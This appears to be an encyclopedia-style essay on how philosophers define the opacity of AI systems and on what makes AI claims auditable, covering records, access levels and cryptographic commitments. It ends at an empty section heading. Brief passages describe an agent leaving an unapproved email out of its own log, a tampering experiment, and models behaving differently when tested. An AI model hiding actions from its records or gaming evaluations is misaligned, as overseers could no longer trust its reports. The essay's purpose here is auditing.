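# Opacity and Auditability of AI Systems

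## How opacity is defined

An AI system is opaque to a person when that person does not know, or cannot know, how the system reaches its results. Everyday speech has "black box" for the same condition. Opacity troubles people who did not build a system and still have to rely on it or judge it: a doctor with a diagnosis on her screen, a loan applicant with a letter of refusal, an inspector who must decide whether to believe a developer's account of its own product. Philosophers of science were arguing about it in the 2000s, over computer simulations, before neural networks became the standard example. Scholars have since proposed several definitions, and these disagree about actual cases, including what happens to opacity when a company publishes its model. (Whether an outsider can check a claim about an opaque system is the separate question of auditability.)

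### Written programs and trained models

In an ordinary program, a person writes the rules. A lender's program might start every applicant at 40 points, add 20 for a steady job, subtract 15 for each missed payment and refuse anyone who ends below 50. Somebody chose each of these rules and can usually say why.

A trained model's rules come from a training procedure rather than from a programmer. Developers choose a general mathematical form, typically a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units ("neurons"). Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes a result on. Developers then collect examples of the task, called training data, and run a procedure that gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the examples. After training, the weights determine what the model does with any input.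 Activations are the intermediate values that the units compute while processing an input, so they change from input to input while the weights stay fixed.

A network small enough to write out has both. Suppose an office wants to flag forms that carry exactly one of two required signatures. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for a signature that is there and 0 for one that is missing:

- h₁ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, otherwise 0
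- h₂ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, otherwise 0
- flag = 1 if h₁ − h₂ > 0.5, otherwise 0

The unit h₁ activates when a form has at least one signature, and h₂ activates when it has both. The network flags a form when h₁ is active and h₂ is not. The whole model consists of six weights (five are 1 and one is −1) and three thresholds. For a form with both signatures, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, so the flag is 0.

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, runs on similar arithmetic with billions of weights. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of a text. Customers usually use the model as part of a system that also includes an operator's instructions, filters, tools and other users.

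### Not knowing the relevant elements

Most later work starts from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) replied to two critics who thought computer simulations raised few new philosophical problems. He argued that simulations push human beings away from the centre of science, partly because nobody can follow what happens between the model and its output. He defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know some epistemically relevant element of the process at t. In a stronger sense, a process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements. Humphreys thought most simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, because the computations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or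 understand them.

The definition treats someone who has missed a single step the same as someone who knows nothing. Humphreys noticed this and left readers to define partial opacity for themselves. San Pedro takes up that task in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* and argues that opacity comes in degrees.

The clause about time also matters. Experts often recommend updating machine-learning systems regularly, because performance drops when the data a system is used on drift away from the data it learned from. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, connects these updates with a problem he calls "update opacity", which affects people who make decisions with the system's help. A doctor who understood last year's version may understand this year's much less well. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines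 a system as opaque when the responsible person cannot survey the steps from a known input to a known, desirable output in a timely manner. Under this definition, the same system may be opaque to a doctor with ten minutes and transparent to an investigator with six months.

The term "epistemically relevant" is hard to apply. Humphreys says only that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process, and that in a mathematical proof one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to count. Why a neural network is opaque depends almost entirely on which elements count as relevant. If they are the arithmetical steps, a patient person could check any one of them, but there are too many to check them all. If they include what the network has learned, such as which pattern in a photograph a group of weights responds to, a person could have a complete list of the steps and still not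 know this.

Humphreys himself later moved towards the wider reading. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports that in 2021 he attributed "representational opacity" to deep networks, with the consequence that no one can tell how the model represents the thing under study. Scientists used to do part of that representing by hand, for instance by choosing which features of the data to measure, and the learning system now does it.

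The choice of reading also affects how strong a claim one can make. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which deals mainly with military AI, claims that virtually all machine-learning systems with large training sets are opaque both in practice and in principle. Their size alone makes them opaque in practice. Calling them opaque in principle requires the wider reading, because on the narrow one anyone with the weights and enough time could inspect every step of a network.

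### Secrecy, illiteracy and scale

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* classifies opacity by its source. Facchini and Termine's *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* lists the sources she identified as deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and how algorithms operate at the scale at which people apply them.

The lender's points formula is opaque because of secrecy if the lender keeps it as a trade secret. A hospital's triage program is opaque because of illiteracy if the hospital publishes the full source code but a patient cannot read code. The Large Hadron Collider provides a real example of opacity because of scale. Physicists at this particle accelerator keep only about 100 of the 600 million collision events detected each second, and some of them have considered using deep neural networks to do the sorting. The philosopher Kathleen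 Creel reports in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that nobody could reconstruct such a network's decisions as reasons why one event was interesting and another was not, and that some physicists called the prospect "a nightmare". The physicists would own the network and could read its code, so neither secrecy nor illiteracy would explain the opacity. Creel quotes Burrell, who attributes it to a "mismatch" between optimisation in a great many dimensions and the demands of human-scale reasoning.

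Disclosure by itself removes only secrecy. An applicant who can add and subtract will understand the lender's formula as soon as she sees it. Disclosing the hospital's code does not help the patient directly, but it lets an expert read the code on her behalf. Disclosure does not help the physicists, because they already have everything that could be disclosed.

*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) classifies opacity by who lacks knowledge of a system. Opacity is "shallow" when the system's subjects do not know what it does, "standard" when the analysts do not know either, and "deep" when the analysts cannot possibly know what it might do. The lender's formula is opaque only in the shallow sense. The paper applies these categories to privacy, arguing that when neither group can say what data processing amounts to, subjects cannot give informed consent to it and analysts cannot guarantee anonymity.

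### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel focuses on opacity that affects even skilled people, leaving aside secrecy and technical illiteracy. She distinguishes three forms of transparency, the opposite of opacity. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule that turns inputs into outputs. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, with the actual hardware and data used. A person can have any one of these without the others.

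The signature network can have all three. Its algorithm is "flag a form with exactly one signature", which can be confirmed by testing all four possible inputs. Its structure is how h₁ and h₂ divide the task. Its nine numbers do not show what happened to a particular form, so understanding a run also requires looking at the input as the machine received it. If the scanner mistook a coffee stain for a signature, for example, the network followed its rule correctly but the office still got the wrong answer.

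Large language models lack functional transparency. Their developers wrote the learning algorithm, but Creel distinguishes this from the algorithm the model has learned, which nobody can state. Structural transparency is limited. An engineer who has the weights can trace every multiplication behind an answer. Creel grants that such tracing is possible, at least for smaller networks, but denies that it amounts to understanding, since the observer still could not tell why the network succeeded or how much each neuron contributed. Interpretability researchers try to recover this knowledge piece by piece. Run transparency depends on records. An operator can log the exact input text, including instructions the user never saw, along with the model version and the random choices made during the run, while the user usually has only her own side of the exchange.

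Training is also a run, and a conversation log doesn't help explain it. Creel's example is DeepDream, a Google tool that researchers used to turn random noise into images that a network classified as a given object. The images for "dumbbell" included attached forearms and biceps, so the researchers suspected that the training photographs had seldom shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency because the images revealed a feature of the training data that people were unlikely to guess from the network's correct answers.

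She also corrects Humphreys on two points. First, she argues that speed is irrelevant, since even a trivial calculation runs too fast to watch, yet a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. Second, a person may trace every step of a process without learning how the steps work together to produce the result.

Opacity is not unique to machine learning. Climate models accumulate "kludges", local fixes that make the software work but have no principled basis, until even their developers can no longer follow the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same calculation through two standard cosmology packages, both written entirely by people, and found coding errors that their field had not known about.

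### Input, procedure and output

Humphreys left open what it is to know a process and which of its elements count. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022) try to answer both questions in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*. They start from the textbook description of an algorithm as a procedure that takes an input and produces an output. They propose that an algorithm is opaque to a person at a given time when she lacks epistemic justification for at least one of its input, procedure, or output. In their example of face recognition, a user may not know which photographs the network learned from (input). She may not know what a convolution is, one of the network's internal operations (procedure). Or the network may report two different people where she knows there is one (output).

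They then put the definition into a logic of evidence:

opaque = ¬K(input) ∨ ¬□(procedure) ∨ ¬B(output)

Here ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". K holds when the input data are present in every situation the person considers possible. □ holds when at least one body of her evidence supports the procedure throughout, even if she has other evidence against it. B holds when the output is true on every way of combining as much of her evidence as possible without contradiction.

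A year later the same pair and a third colleague judged this version too idealised and rebuilt it for trained classifiers. *A logical approach to algorithmic opacity* (Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero, 2023) describes a classifier that identifies photos of dogs by head shape, nose shape and whisker length. A user gives it a photo of a cat whose head looks like a dog's. The classifier is opaque to her by its input if she is unaware that it checks head shape, by its procedure if she has evidence about how it handles cats but none about how it would handle a wolf, and by its output if it calls the cat a dog and she believes this is wrong. Two of the conditions for avoiding opacity are weaker than before. For the input, she need only think it possible that the photo matches the classifier's features in the way it does, and for the output, it is enough that she does not disbelieve the result.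 The condition on procedure was not relaxed in this way, and it now requires evidence about every possible input.

The clause on procedure covers a situation the other definitions miss, in which someone knows how a system treated one case but not how it will treat the next. The clause on output looks like a mistake. Suppose the lender publishes its formula with a typing error, so that a missed payment deducts 150 points instead of the intended 15. An applicant who reads every line and rightly rejects the result would have to call the formula opaque, even though she understands it. The split is also not fully stable. The 2022 paper counts the training images as input and the 2023 paper counts the training set as procedure, so "input opacity" means something different in each.

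### Who is asking, and why

Facchini and Termine think that all such schemes focus too much on the insides of the machine. In their account, what people mean by "opaque" depends on their purposes, background knowledge and cognitive abilities. Computer scientists commonly treat neural networks as opaque by nature, and short rule lists and simple linear formulas as transparent by nature, because they mostly want to check a program's inner working and its reliability. But neuroscientists who study human vision regard deep networks as *more* transparent than rule-based models, because a network indicates how something built roughly like a brain could carry out the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how certain mutations lead to a disease will find a neural network and a simple decision tree equally opaque, since neither contains that mechanism.

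Their own taxonomy has three branches. *Access* opacity, the most familiar, means that a person cannot get at the training data, the training procedure or the learned model at the level of description that suits her. Those levels run from a general statement of what the system computes to its physical execution on a chip. *Semantic* opacity means that she cannot attach a meaning to what the system stores or to the steps of its inferences. For example, a weight in a deep network has no standard meaning beyond being the value that kept errors low. *Link* opacity arises when scientists model a phenomenon with a system that predicts it well but does not give them the causes, mechanisms or laws they need.

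Link opacity is a loose use of the term "opacity", since the biologist may understand every branch of her decision tree, and what she lacks is knowledge of genes. But the main argument holds without link opacity, and it implies that calling a system opaque is incomplete without saying to whom and for what. Sullivan goes further in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, arguing that even among researchers with the same interests, values other than the pursuit of knowledge shape the problem, because the risk of being wrong raises the standard of outside validation that a model has to meet.

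### A secret formula and a published model

Two cases show how the definitions differ. The first is the lender's short, hand-written, secret points formula, as seen by a refused applicant. The second is a large language model whose weights are public, as seen by a skilled engineer who has downloaded them.

| Definition | Secret formula, for the applicant | Published weights, for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
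| Humphreys, opaque | Yes, until the lender shows it to her | Yes |
| Humphreys, essentially opaque | No; she could follow it easily | Yes, if every computing step counts; unsettled, if what counts is what the weights represent |
| Burrell | Yes, through secrecy | Yes, through scale |
| Creel | Outside her account; the lender's own programmers can have all three transparencies | Yes as to the algorithm, only partly as to the code; the run depends on logs |
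| Kubyshkina and Petrolo | Yes, by procedure | Yes, by procedure, and by input too if the training data stay private |
| Facchini and Termine | Yes, if she wants to know why the lender refused her | Yes, if he asks why the model gave an answer; no, if he only wants to know whether two firms run the same model |

The table entry is "unsettled" because a definition that requires knowledge to be impossible cannot yet be applied to language models with confidence. No human will ever read through all the computing steps behind a model's answers, so knowing all of those steps is impossible. But whether people could come to know what the weights *represent* is an open research question.

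A lender that publishes its formula gives applicants everything its own programmers know about the rule. Publishing a model's weights also gives outside engineers the same object the developer has, but the developer doesn't know what training produced and so can't explain it to them.

### Unpredictability, interpretability and explanation

Scientists who call machine learning opaque have several complaints, for example that they struggle to predict a model's outcomes. Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, collects such complaints and treats them as symptoms that Humphreys's notion of opacity might explain. The notion fits some forms of machine learning and explains part of the trouble, but there are other causes, such as the current lack of informative higher-level descriptions of these models. According to Beisbart, "opacity" can be either an umbrella term for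 all the difficulties or a name for one specific problem that does much to explain them. The umbrella term has the drawback of grouping difficulties that can occur separately.

Opacity is different from unpredictability, since a process can be fully transparent and still hard to predict. Conway's Game of Life switches the squares of a grid on and off by a few simple rules, but for many starting patterns the only way to find out what happens is to run the game. An opaque process can also be predictable. Creel cites Ray Fair's 1978 model of American elections, in which a strong economy returns the party in power. The correlation is fairly robust, but it reveals nothing about the process that produces it. Language models are also unpredictable in a harmless way, because operators commonly let chance pick among likely next words, so the same question may get two different answers.

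Researchers mostly use "interpretability" to mean how well a competent person can follow what a model's parts do. One strict standard, from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, is that a person could step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The signature network and the lender's formula meet this standard, but a language model does not. The applicant who has never seen the lender's formula still has no idea why she was refused, so an interpretable model may be opaque to the person it affects.

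An output is explainable if someone can produce an account of it that another person can use. One method, LIME, explains a single decision by querying the classifier on similar cases and fitting a simple formula to its behaviour there. Applied to a diagnostic system, it might give a doctor "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as the grounds for "flu", although the system itself weighed hundreds or thousands of tiny factors and never produced such a list. Creel still counts LIME as a partial gain in functional transparency, since the list is faithful to the system's behaviour in cases close to that patient's. Gim takes a stricter view in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, using the philosopher Florian Boge's distinction between how training changes a network and what the network has learned. Gim argues that many existing explanation methods mainly address how visible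 the computation is and leave the learned structure largely unresolved. Trust based on explanations would need access to that structure, which a record of good predictions does not provide.

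## What an audit is and what makes a system auditable

A loan applicant who is refused and given an explanation cannot tell whether the stated reasons are the real ones, or whether the lender uses the program the explanation describes. In an audit, someone who did not build the program checks these things. Finance, health care and food safety relied on audits long before anyone audited an AI system. Writers on AI have borrowed much of their vocabulary from these fields, but do not all use it in the same way.

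### Two definitions of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the current edition of ISO 19011, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. These criteria are requirements that may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the audited organisation's own policies.

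*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) surveys 341 academic audit studies along with the work of journalists, regulators, law firms and consultancies. It defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as its aim. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines an agent as accountable to a forum if the forum can demand information about the agent's actions, discuss it with the agent and impose sanctions.

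Both definitions require independence and something fixed in advance to check against. ISO also requires documentation, while Birhane and colleagues require that the audit could have consequences. If a company's auditors check its filing rules every year and nobody ever acts on the results, ISO would count this as an audit, but Birhane and colleagues probably would not. They also exclude academic papers that study fairness in the abstract or test a hypothetical model the researchers trained for the purpose, because these papers don't target a real product.

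Both definitions require less independence than the word suggests. ISO allows an organisation to audit itself. Birhane and colleagues accept a team inside the company, provided it is adequately separate from the engineers who built the system. An ISO note in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* entry gives the minimum requirement, which is that the people checking an object must not be responsible for it.

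### Object, criterion, evidence, conclusion, assurance

Suppose a regulator sends an auditor to the lender with the points formula. She first needs an object to audit, such as "version 7 of the scoring program, as it ran in March". "The lender's AI" would be too vague, since the lender may run several programs and change them. She also needs a criterion to check it against, such as "each missed payment costs an applicant 15 points, and nothing else about payments counts". Birhane and colleagues found that auditors' criteria ranged from loose lists of AI principles to precise numerical thresholds. With a loose criterion, two competent auditors can disagree about the same evidence.

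Her evidence might be the program's code, a sample of March applications and the scores they received. ISO separates the *findings*, which come from comparing each piece of evidence with the criteria, from the *conclusion*, which the auditor draws from all the findings. She might find two wrong scores and still conclude that the program followed the formula, if a clerk's typing caused both errors.

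An audit's conclusion also carries a level of assurance. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, defines two. For *reasonable* assurance, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives an opinion ("the program followed the formula"). For *limited* assurance, she does less work and reports only that nothing came to her attention to suggest that the program departed from the formula. Readers easily mistake this report for an opinion that the program followed the formula.

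An auditor who finds no errors in a random sample can calculate how strong that evidence is. If the program had scored 5% of a large set of March applications wrongly, a random sample of 59 would contain no errors with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. A clean sample of 59 is good evidence that the error rate was below 5%. With a sample of 20, the probability is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a clean result is much weaker evidence. Most evidence in AI audits does not come from random samples, so auditors cannot calculate its strength this way.

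*Assurance and Audit*, published by the Open Group, an industry standards body, treats audit as one of several kinds of assurance and suggests that work with weak or missing criteria is better called advice.

### Who audits, and for whom

ISO sorts audits by who carries them out. In a first-party or internal audit, the organisation audits itself or has someone do it on its behalf. Customers and other interested parties carry out second-party audits, and independent bodies such as certifiers and regulators carry out third-party audits. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) similarly calls an audit internal when the organisation's own audit team does it, and external when a third party does.

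Birhane and colleagues instead call an auditor internal if it has any contractual relationship to the target, and external if it has none. The two usages conflict when a company hires a firm for an audit required by law, as large online platforms must do under the EU's Digital Services Act. ISO would call the firm a third party, while Birhane and colleagues class it as internal.

Their distinction is useful because a contract gives auditors access to documents and staff, but the company usually chooses and pays them. Auditors without a contract pick their own targets, but they struggle to get information and risk retaliation when they publish. *Outsider Oversight* notes that policy proposals for algorithmic audits have tended to favour audits that the audited company commissions, pays for and controls. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*,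 consider internal auditing insufficient.

According to *Independent evaluations*, by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), companies that evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders, but pressure to make internal reviews public can make those reviews less candid. Laws can specify who chooses the auditor, and some now require outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models.

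### Evaluations

Developers often publish *evaluations*, which are tests run on a model or system. An evaluation can provide evidence for an audit, but by itself it has no independent judge, often has no stated criterion, and may leave unclear what was tested.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows how little a test score can mean on its own. The test uses 1,187 configurations of AI agents, which are systems that use a model to take actions, such as sending emails, with some independence. It measures how well a method spots agents whose permissions exceed what their tasks need. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. A set of security rules scored 0.654, while flagging every agent scored 0.601. On two of the six sources of configurations, the security rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. On another, a rule that looked only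 at the order in which permissions were listed scored a perfect 1.000. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.654, but a buyer would learn almost nothing from it about how well the rules would work on her own agents.

### Auditability, transparency and explainability

Auditability is the degree to which a system's records, access arrangements and design let an outsider audit it. Published definitions differ in what they emphasize.

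The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page presents the High-Level Expert Group on AI's view that auditability "enables the assessment of algorithms, data and design processes", without specifying who does the assessing. The group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) places auditability under accountability, next to risk management. According to Li and Goel (2024), whom Verma and colleagues quote, auditability lets interested third parties probe and review an algorithm's behaviour because someone has disclosed the necessary information. Cobbe and colleagues (2021) prefer the term "reviewability", by which they mean rigorous technical and organisational record-keeping, with access to logs that show the context in which people used the system, so that others can judge whether its use was legal.

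Verma and colleagues combine these notions, defining auditability as the capacity of a system, and of the processes behind it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards. Including the processes seems right, because many obstacles to an audit lie outside the model. Even a company with a simple model is hard to audit if it has no record of when it changed the model.

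In their account, transparency is the availability of information about a system, and explainability is making its workings understandable to people. They hold that both help, but that a system can be auditable without either. If the lender publishes its formula but keeps no records, it is transparent and its decisions are easy to explain, yet no auditor can check whether it used that formula in March. Another lender might run a secret neural network that nobody understands, and keep every version, input and score for a regulator to examine. The regulator could audit many claims about this lender, while the applicants, who see none of these records, could audit none. Auditability, like opacity, therefore depends on who is examining the system.

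### The records an audit needs

An auditor who arrives after the fact depends on what other people wrote down. The main records are:

- Data provenance: where the training data came from, how the developer selected and labelled them, and whom they leave out.
- Versions: what each release of the system contained, when it went into use and what changed.
- Design decisions: what the developer set out to optimise, which alternatives it rejected and why.
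- Test results: what the developer tested, on which version, with what data and result, and who signed the report.
- Event logs: what the system did in use, with its inputs, outputs and times.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires such records for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems for hiring, policing and credit scoring (listed in Annex III) and AI in products such as medical devices (covered by Annex I). Article 11 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name) to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market and to keep it up to date.

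Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which closely match the first four records above. The provider must describe where the training data came from and how it obtained, selected and cleaned them. It must also give the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones, the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, and the testing procedures, with test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. National authorities can demand this documentation, as can "notified bodies", independent organisations that EU states appoint to check certain high-risk systems before sale.

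Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks, track the system after sale and let its users monitor it. The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. These include the times of each use and the reference database. Providers must keep documentation for ten years but generally need to keep logs for only six months. An investigator who starts a year after an incident may therefore find a full description of the system but no record of what it did.

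None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set them to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses, but an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them. Zhao reports that they now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

Other public bodies give more detail on particular records. *Checklist for AI Auditing*, which Galdon Clavell wrote for the EU's data protection board in 2023, tells inspectors to look for the training parameters of every version. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4*, which sets out rules for government agencies, suggests logging who changed a system, on what authority and why. Records are often worse in practice. Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to regard documentation as time-consuming and optional.

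### When a claim can be checked

Records are no use in an audit if nobody has said what they are supposed to prove. Zhao considers a claim about an AI agent auditable when four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records (which must be obtainable and have named writers), and the decision rule. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. The approach adapts ISAE 3000, under which an auditor checks, before accepting a job, whether the criteria are suitable and whether she can get the evidence.

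In Zhao's worked example, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm claims that "a person approves every external email". The claim names no period, policy or record. Zhao rewrites it to say that for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a signed-in person had already approved a permission naming its recipient and attachment. The relevant records are the log the agent writes itself, the authorisation server's record of permissions and the mail gateway's record of deliveries.

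An audit can find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the server's complete log holds no matching permission. That one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. For another email, the server's log was lost in a storage migration. The verdict is undecidable because the permission may have existed. In a third case, the agent's log has a valid digital signature and lists three emails, while the gateway shows four. The signature proves who supplied the entries, but not that the log is complete.

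The last case shows why an auditor who reads only the agent's log can never correctly say "supported". Two histories of March could leave identical logs. In one, every email had permission. In the other, the agent also sent an email without permission and did not log it. The auditor must give the same verdict in both, so she needs a record that the audited party does not write. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers tampered with an agent's log 28 times by omitting or inventing entries. A chain of digital fingerprints linking the log's entries caught none of the 28, and a log kept outside the agent's software caught all of them.

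Refuting a claim is therefore much easier than supporting it. One authenticated violation is enough to refute a claim about a month of emails, whereas supporting it requires evidence that no email is missing from the records. Zhao acknowledges that the email records are invented for teaching and that nobody has yet tested the method on a real agent. Zhao also acknowledges that the method cannot determine what the approving person understood, or whether an email obeyed a rule about meaning, such as "disclose no identifying information".

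Zhao objects that Article 12 requires providers to record events without establishing which records would show whether a given claim is true, or who should write them. A provider could probably comply fully and still lack the records needed to determine whether its most important claims are true.

### Levels of access

Some evidence comes only from the system itself. With *black-box* access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With *white-box* access, she can also inspect or alter the model's weights and activations, which lets her look for internal patterns linked to a behaviour or retrain the model slightly to see what it will do. *Outside-the-box* access covers what surrounds the model, such as training data, code, documents, logs and staff. Some arrangements fall between black-box and white-box access. For example, a developer may show the probability of each possible next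 word, or allow retraining through a controlled interface without handing over the weights.

Someone can have one of these kinds of access and lack another. An engineer who downloads a published language model has white-box access but may know nothing about its training data, while a regulator may read every internal memo and never run the model. One kind of access also cannot replace another. *Auditing AI* gives the example of a hiring system, where the same training data can produce a discriminatory model or a fair one, depending on how the developer uses it. An auditor who has only the data therefore cannot tell which kind of model she is auditing. She could find out more by sending the system matched applications, which requires only black-box access. The data would then help her work out what caused any difference in the results.

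*Global approaches to auditing artificial intelligence* (2024), the International Panel on the Information Environment's review of 78 articles and the policies of 20 countries, concluded that auditors need better access to data and to developers' own records. Researchers have begun to measure experimentally how much extra access improves an audit.

### Is this the version in use?

This evidence applies only to what the auditor examined. If the lender shows her version 7 but scores applicants with version 8, her conclusions may be true of version 7 but useless to the applicants. This can happen without fraud, because companies often update models and sometimes run several at once. Changing a filter or the operator's instructions can also alter behaviour without any change to the weights.

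Records are the usual way to show that the system in use is the one that was documented. Galdon Clavell asks for a digital signature over the entire software package. For the claim that "the deployed agent is the one we documented", Zhao requires identifiers for the model, the tools it can call and the controls around it, all taken from records of actual runs and all matching the documented ones. The weakness is that the company usually writes these records itself.

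Cryptography could reduce the need to trust the company. A *commitment* works like a sealed envelope. The developer takes the weights w and a long random number r, and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any digit of the input changes:

c = H(r, w)

The developer publishes c, a hash of the model's weights and a random number r. Nobody can recover the weights from c, and the developer cannot later produce different weights that match it. When the auditor examines the model, the developer gives her r, and she recomputes the hash to confirm that these are the weights behind c. Without r, anyone could guess the weights of a small model, such as the nine numbers of the signature-checking network, by trying likely values until the hash matched c.

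So far this ties the audit to c. The applicant also needs to know that the same weights produced *her* result. A *zero-knowledge proof* can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that there exist a w and an r such that

H(r, w) = c and f(w, x) = y

where x is her application, y her score, and f the computation that the model performs. She can check the proof against the published c and learn nothing about the weights.

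The main obstacle is that producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the model, which makes it hard to apply to every answer of a large language model. The proof also covers only what the statement includes. If the developer commits to the weights alone, it can still change the instructions and filters, and proofs attached to some answers don't verify the others. Proving that the audited model scored the applicant also doesn't show that the audit was good.

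### Five kinds of claim

Companies and auditors make different kinds of claims about AI systems, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to another. The five labels in the table are not standard terms. Each example concerns a lender that uses a trained model to score applicants.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that can settle it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process: required steps were taken and recorded | Two people who did not build the model tested each version before release | Signed, dated records; interviews with staff | Secrecy |
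| Behaviour: the system did something on the inputs examined | The model gave equal scores to all 500 pairs of test applications that differed only in first name | Black-box access to the right version | Secrecy about versions; missing logs |
| Frequency: the system does something at a certain rate in real use | At most 2% of the loans the model approves end in default | Logs and outcomes from real use | Missing or secret logs |
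| Cause: the system does something for a certain reason | The model refused her because of her missed payments | Controlled changes to inputs; white-box study | Scale |
| Absence: the system has no tendency of a certain kind | The model never scores anyone lower because of ethnicity | Complete testing or proof, for small systems | Scale |

Process claims are the easiest for a company to make auditable because the company controls the records. They also establish the least about the model, since a lender can follow every step of a bad procedure. Secrecy is nearly the only form of opacity that hinders an audit of these claims. Illiteracy, another of Burrell's sources of opacity, doesn't hinder a competent auditor in checking any of the five kinds of claim, but it can stop the applicant from judging the auditor's report.

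An auditor can check claims about a model's behaviour by counting scores, even if she understands little about the model and cannot read its weights. She does need the right version and an accurate record of the inputs and outputs. If she lacks these, the missing knowledge would be what Creel calls run transparency.

Checking a frequency claim requires data from real use, or from test inputs that closely resemble it, and outcomes that can be observed. The lender can count defaults among the people it approved, but not how many of the people it refused would have repaid, because they never got a loan. A claim about how often it wrongly refuses people is therefore much harder to check, even with every log available.

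Claims about what caused a decision are hard to audit when a model's scale makes it opaque. The auditor can remove the missed payments from the application and see whether the score rises. This is useful evidence, but it holds only for this applicant with everything else fixed. It doesn't show whether the model treats missed payments as a sign of unreliability or combines them with the applicant's postcode to guess something else. To find out, the auditor would need to know what the model has learned, and large networks lack this functional transparency. A language model's own statement of its reasons doesn't settle the question, because that statement is another output of the model.

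Whether testing can prove an absence claim depends on the number of possible inputs. Testing all four inputs of the signature network proves that it never flags a form with both signatures, but a language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. A single bad case refutes an absence claim, while good cases cannot prove it as long as some inputs remain untested. This is why the definition by Petrolo and colleagues requires evidence about every possible input. A model may also recognise that someone is testing it and behave differently from how it behaves in use, which is called *evaluation awareness*. In that case, good test results support neither an absence claim nor a frequency claim.

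### Trust without understanding

If claims about a model's behaviour or frequency claims can be justified without knowledge of its internals, perhaps trust can be too. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued this about computer simulations in 2018. They accept Humphreys's point that many simulations are essentially opaque to humans, but deny that this makes belief in the results unjustified. On their view, called computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable process, even if she can't follow the steps. A reliable process is one that yields true results most of the time. The evidence for reliability comes from testing and validating the software, agreement between different models, the process's history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

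Alex John London made a related argument for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still have not settled how lithium stabilises mood, but trials showed that both drugs worked. London argued that requiring an explanation from a diagnostic system sets a standard that much accepted medicine does not meet, and can lead doctors to prefer a less accurate system because they find it easier to follow. Theories about mechanisms are also often wrong, so an explanation can create confidence that the evidence does not support.

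The main objection is that a record supports trust only in cases like those on record, and people often need some understanding of the system to know whether the next case is like them. For example, researchers trained models to predict deaths from pneumonia, and one model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the hospital records because doctors sent such patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have removed the treatment that made it true. The researchers caught the error because the model consisted of readable rules. A neural network trained on the same data could have learned the same pattern without their noticing.

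A reliabilist can answer that nobody had shown the model to be reliable *for that decision*, and that a trial of the decision would have exposed the fault. I think this is a good answer, but it assumes that such a trial is possible and that somebody thinks to run it.

 And a trial is no help where failures are too rare or too harmful to wait for.

The reliabilist argument also depends on audits more than it may appear to. A lender that asks people to trust its model because of its record is making a claim about how often the model is right. Outsiders therefore need to be able to check which version produced the record, which cases it covers, and who counted the failures. Updates complicate this because a new version has no record of its own until people have used it.

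## How COMPAS and a hospital risk score were audited from outcomes

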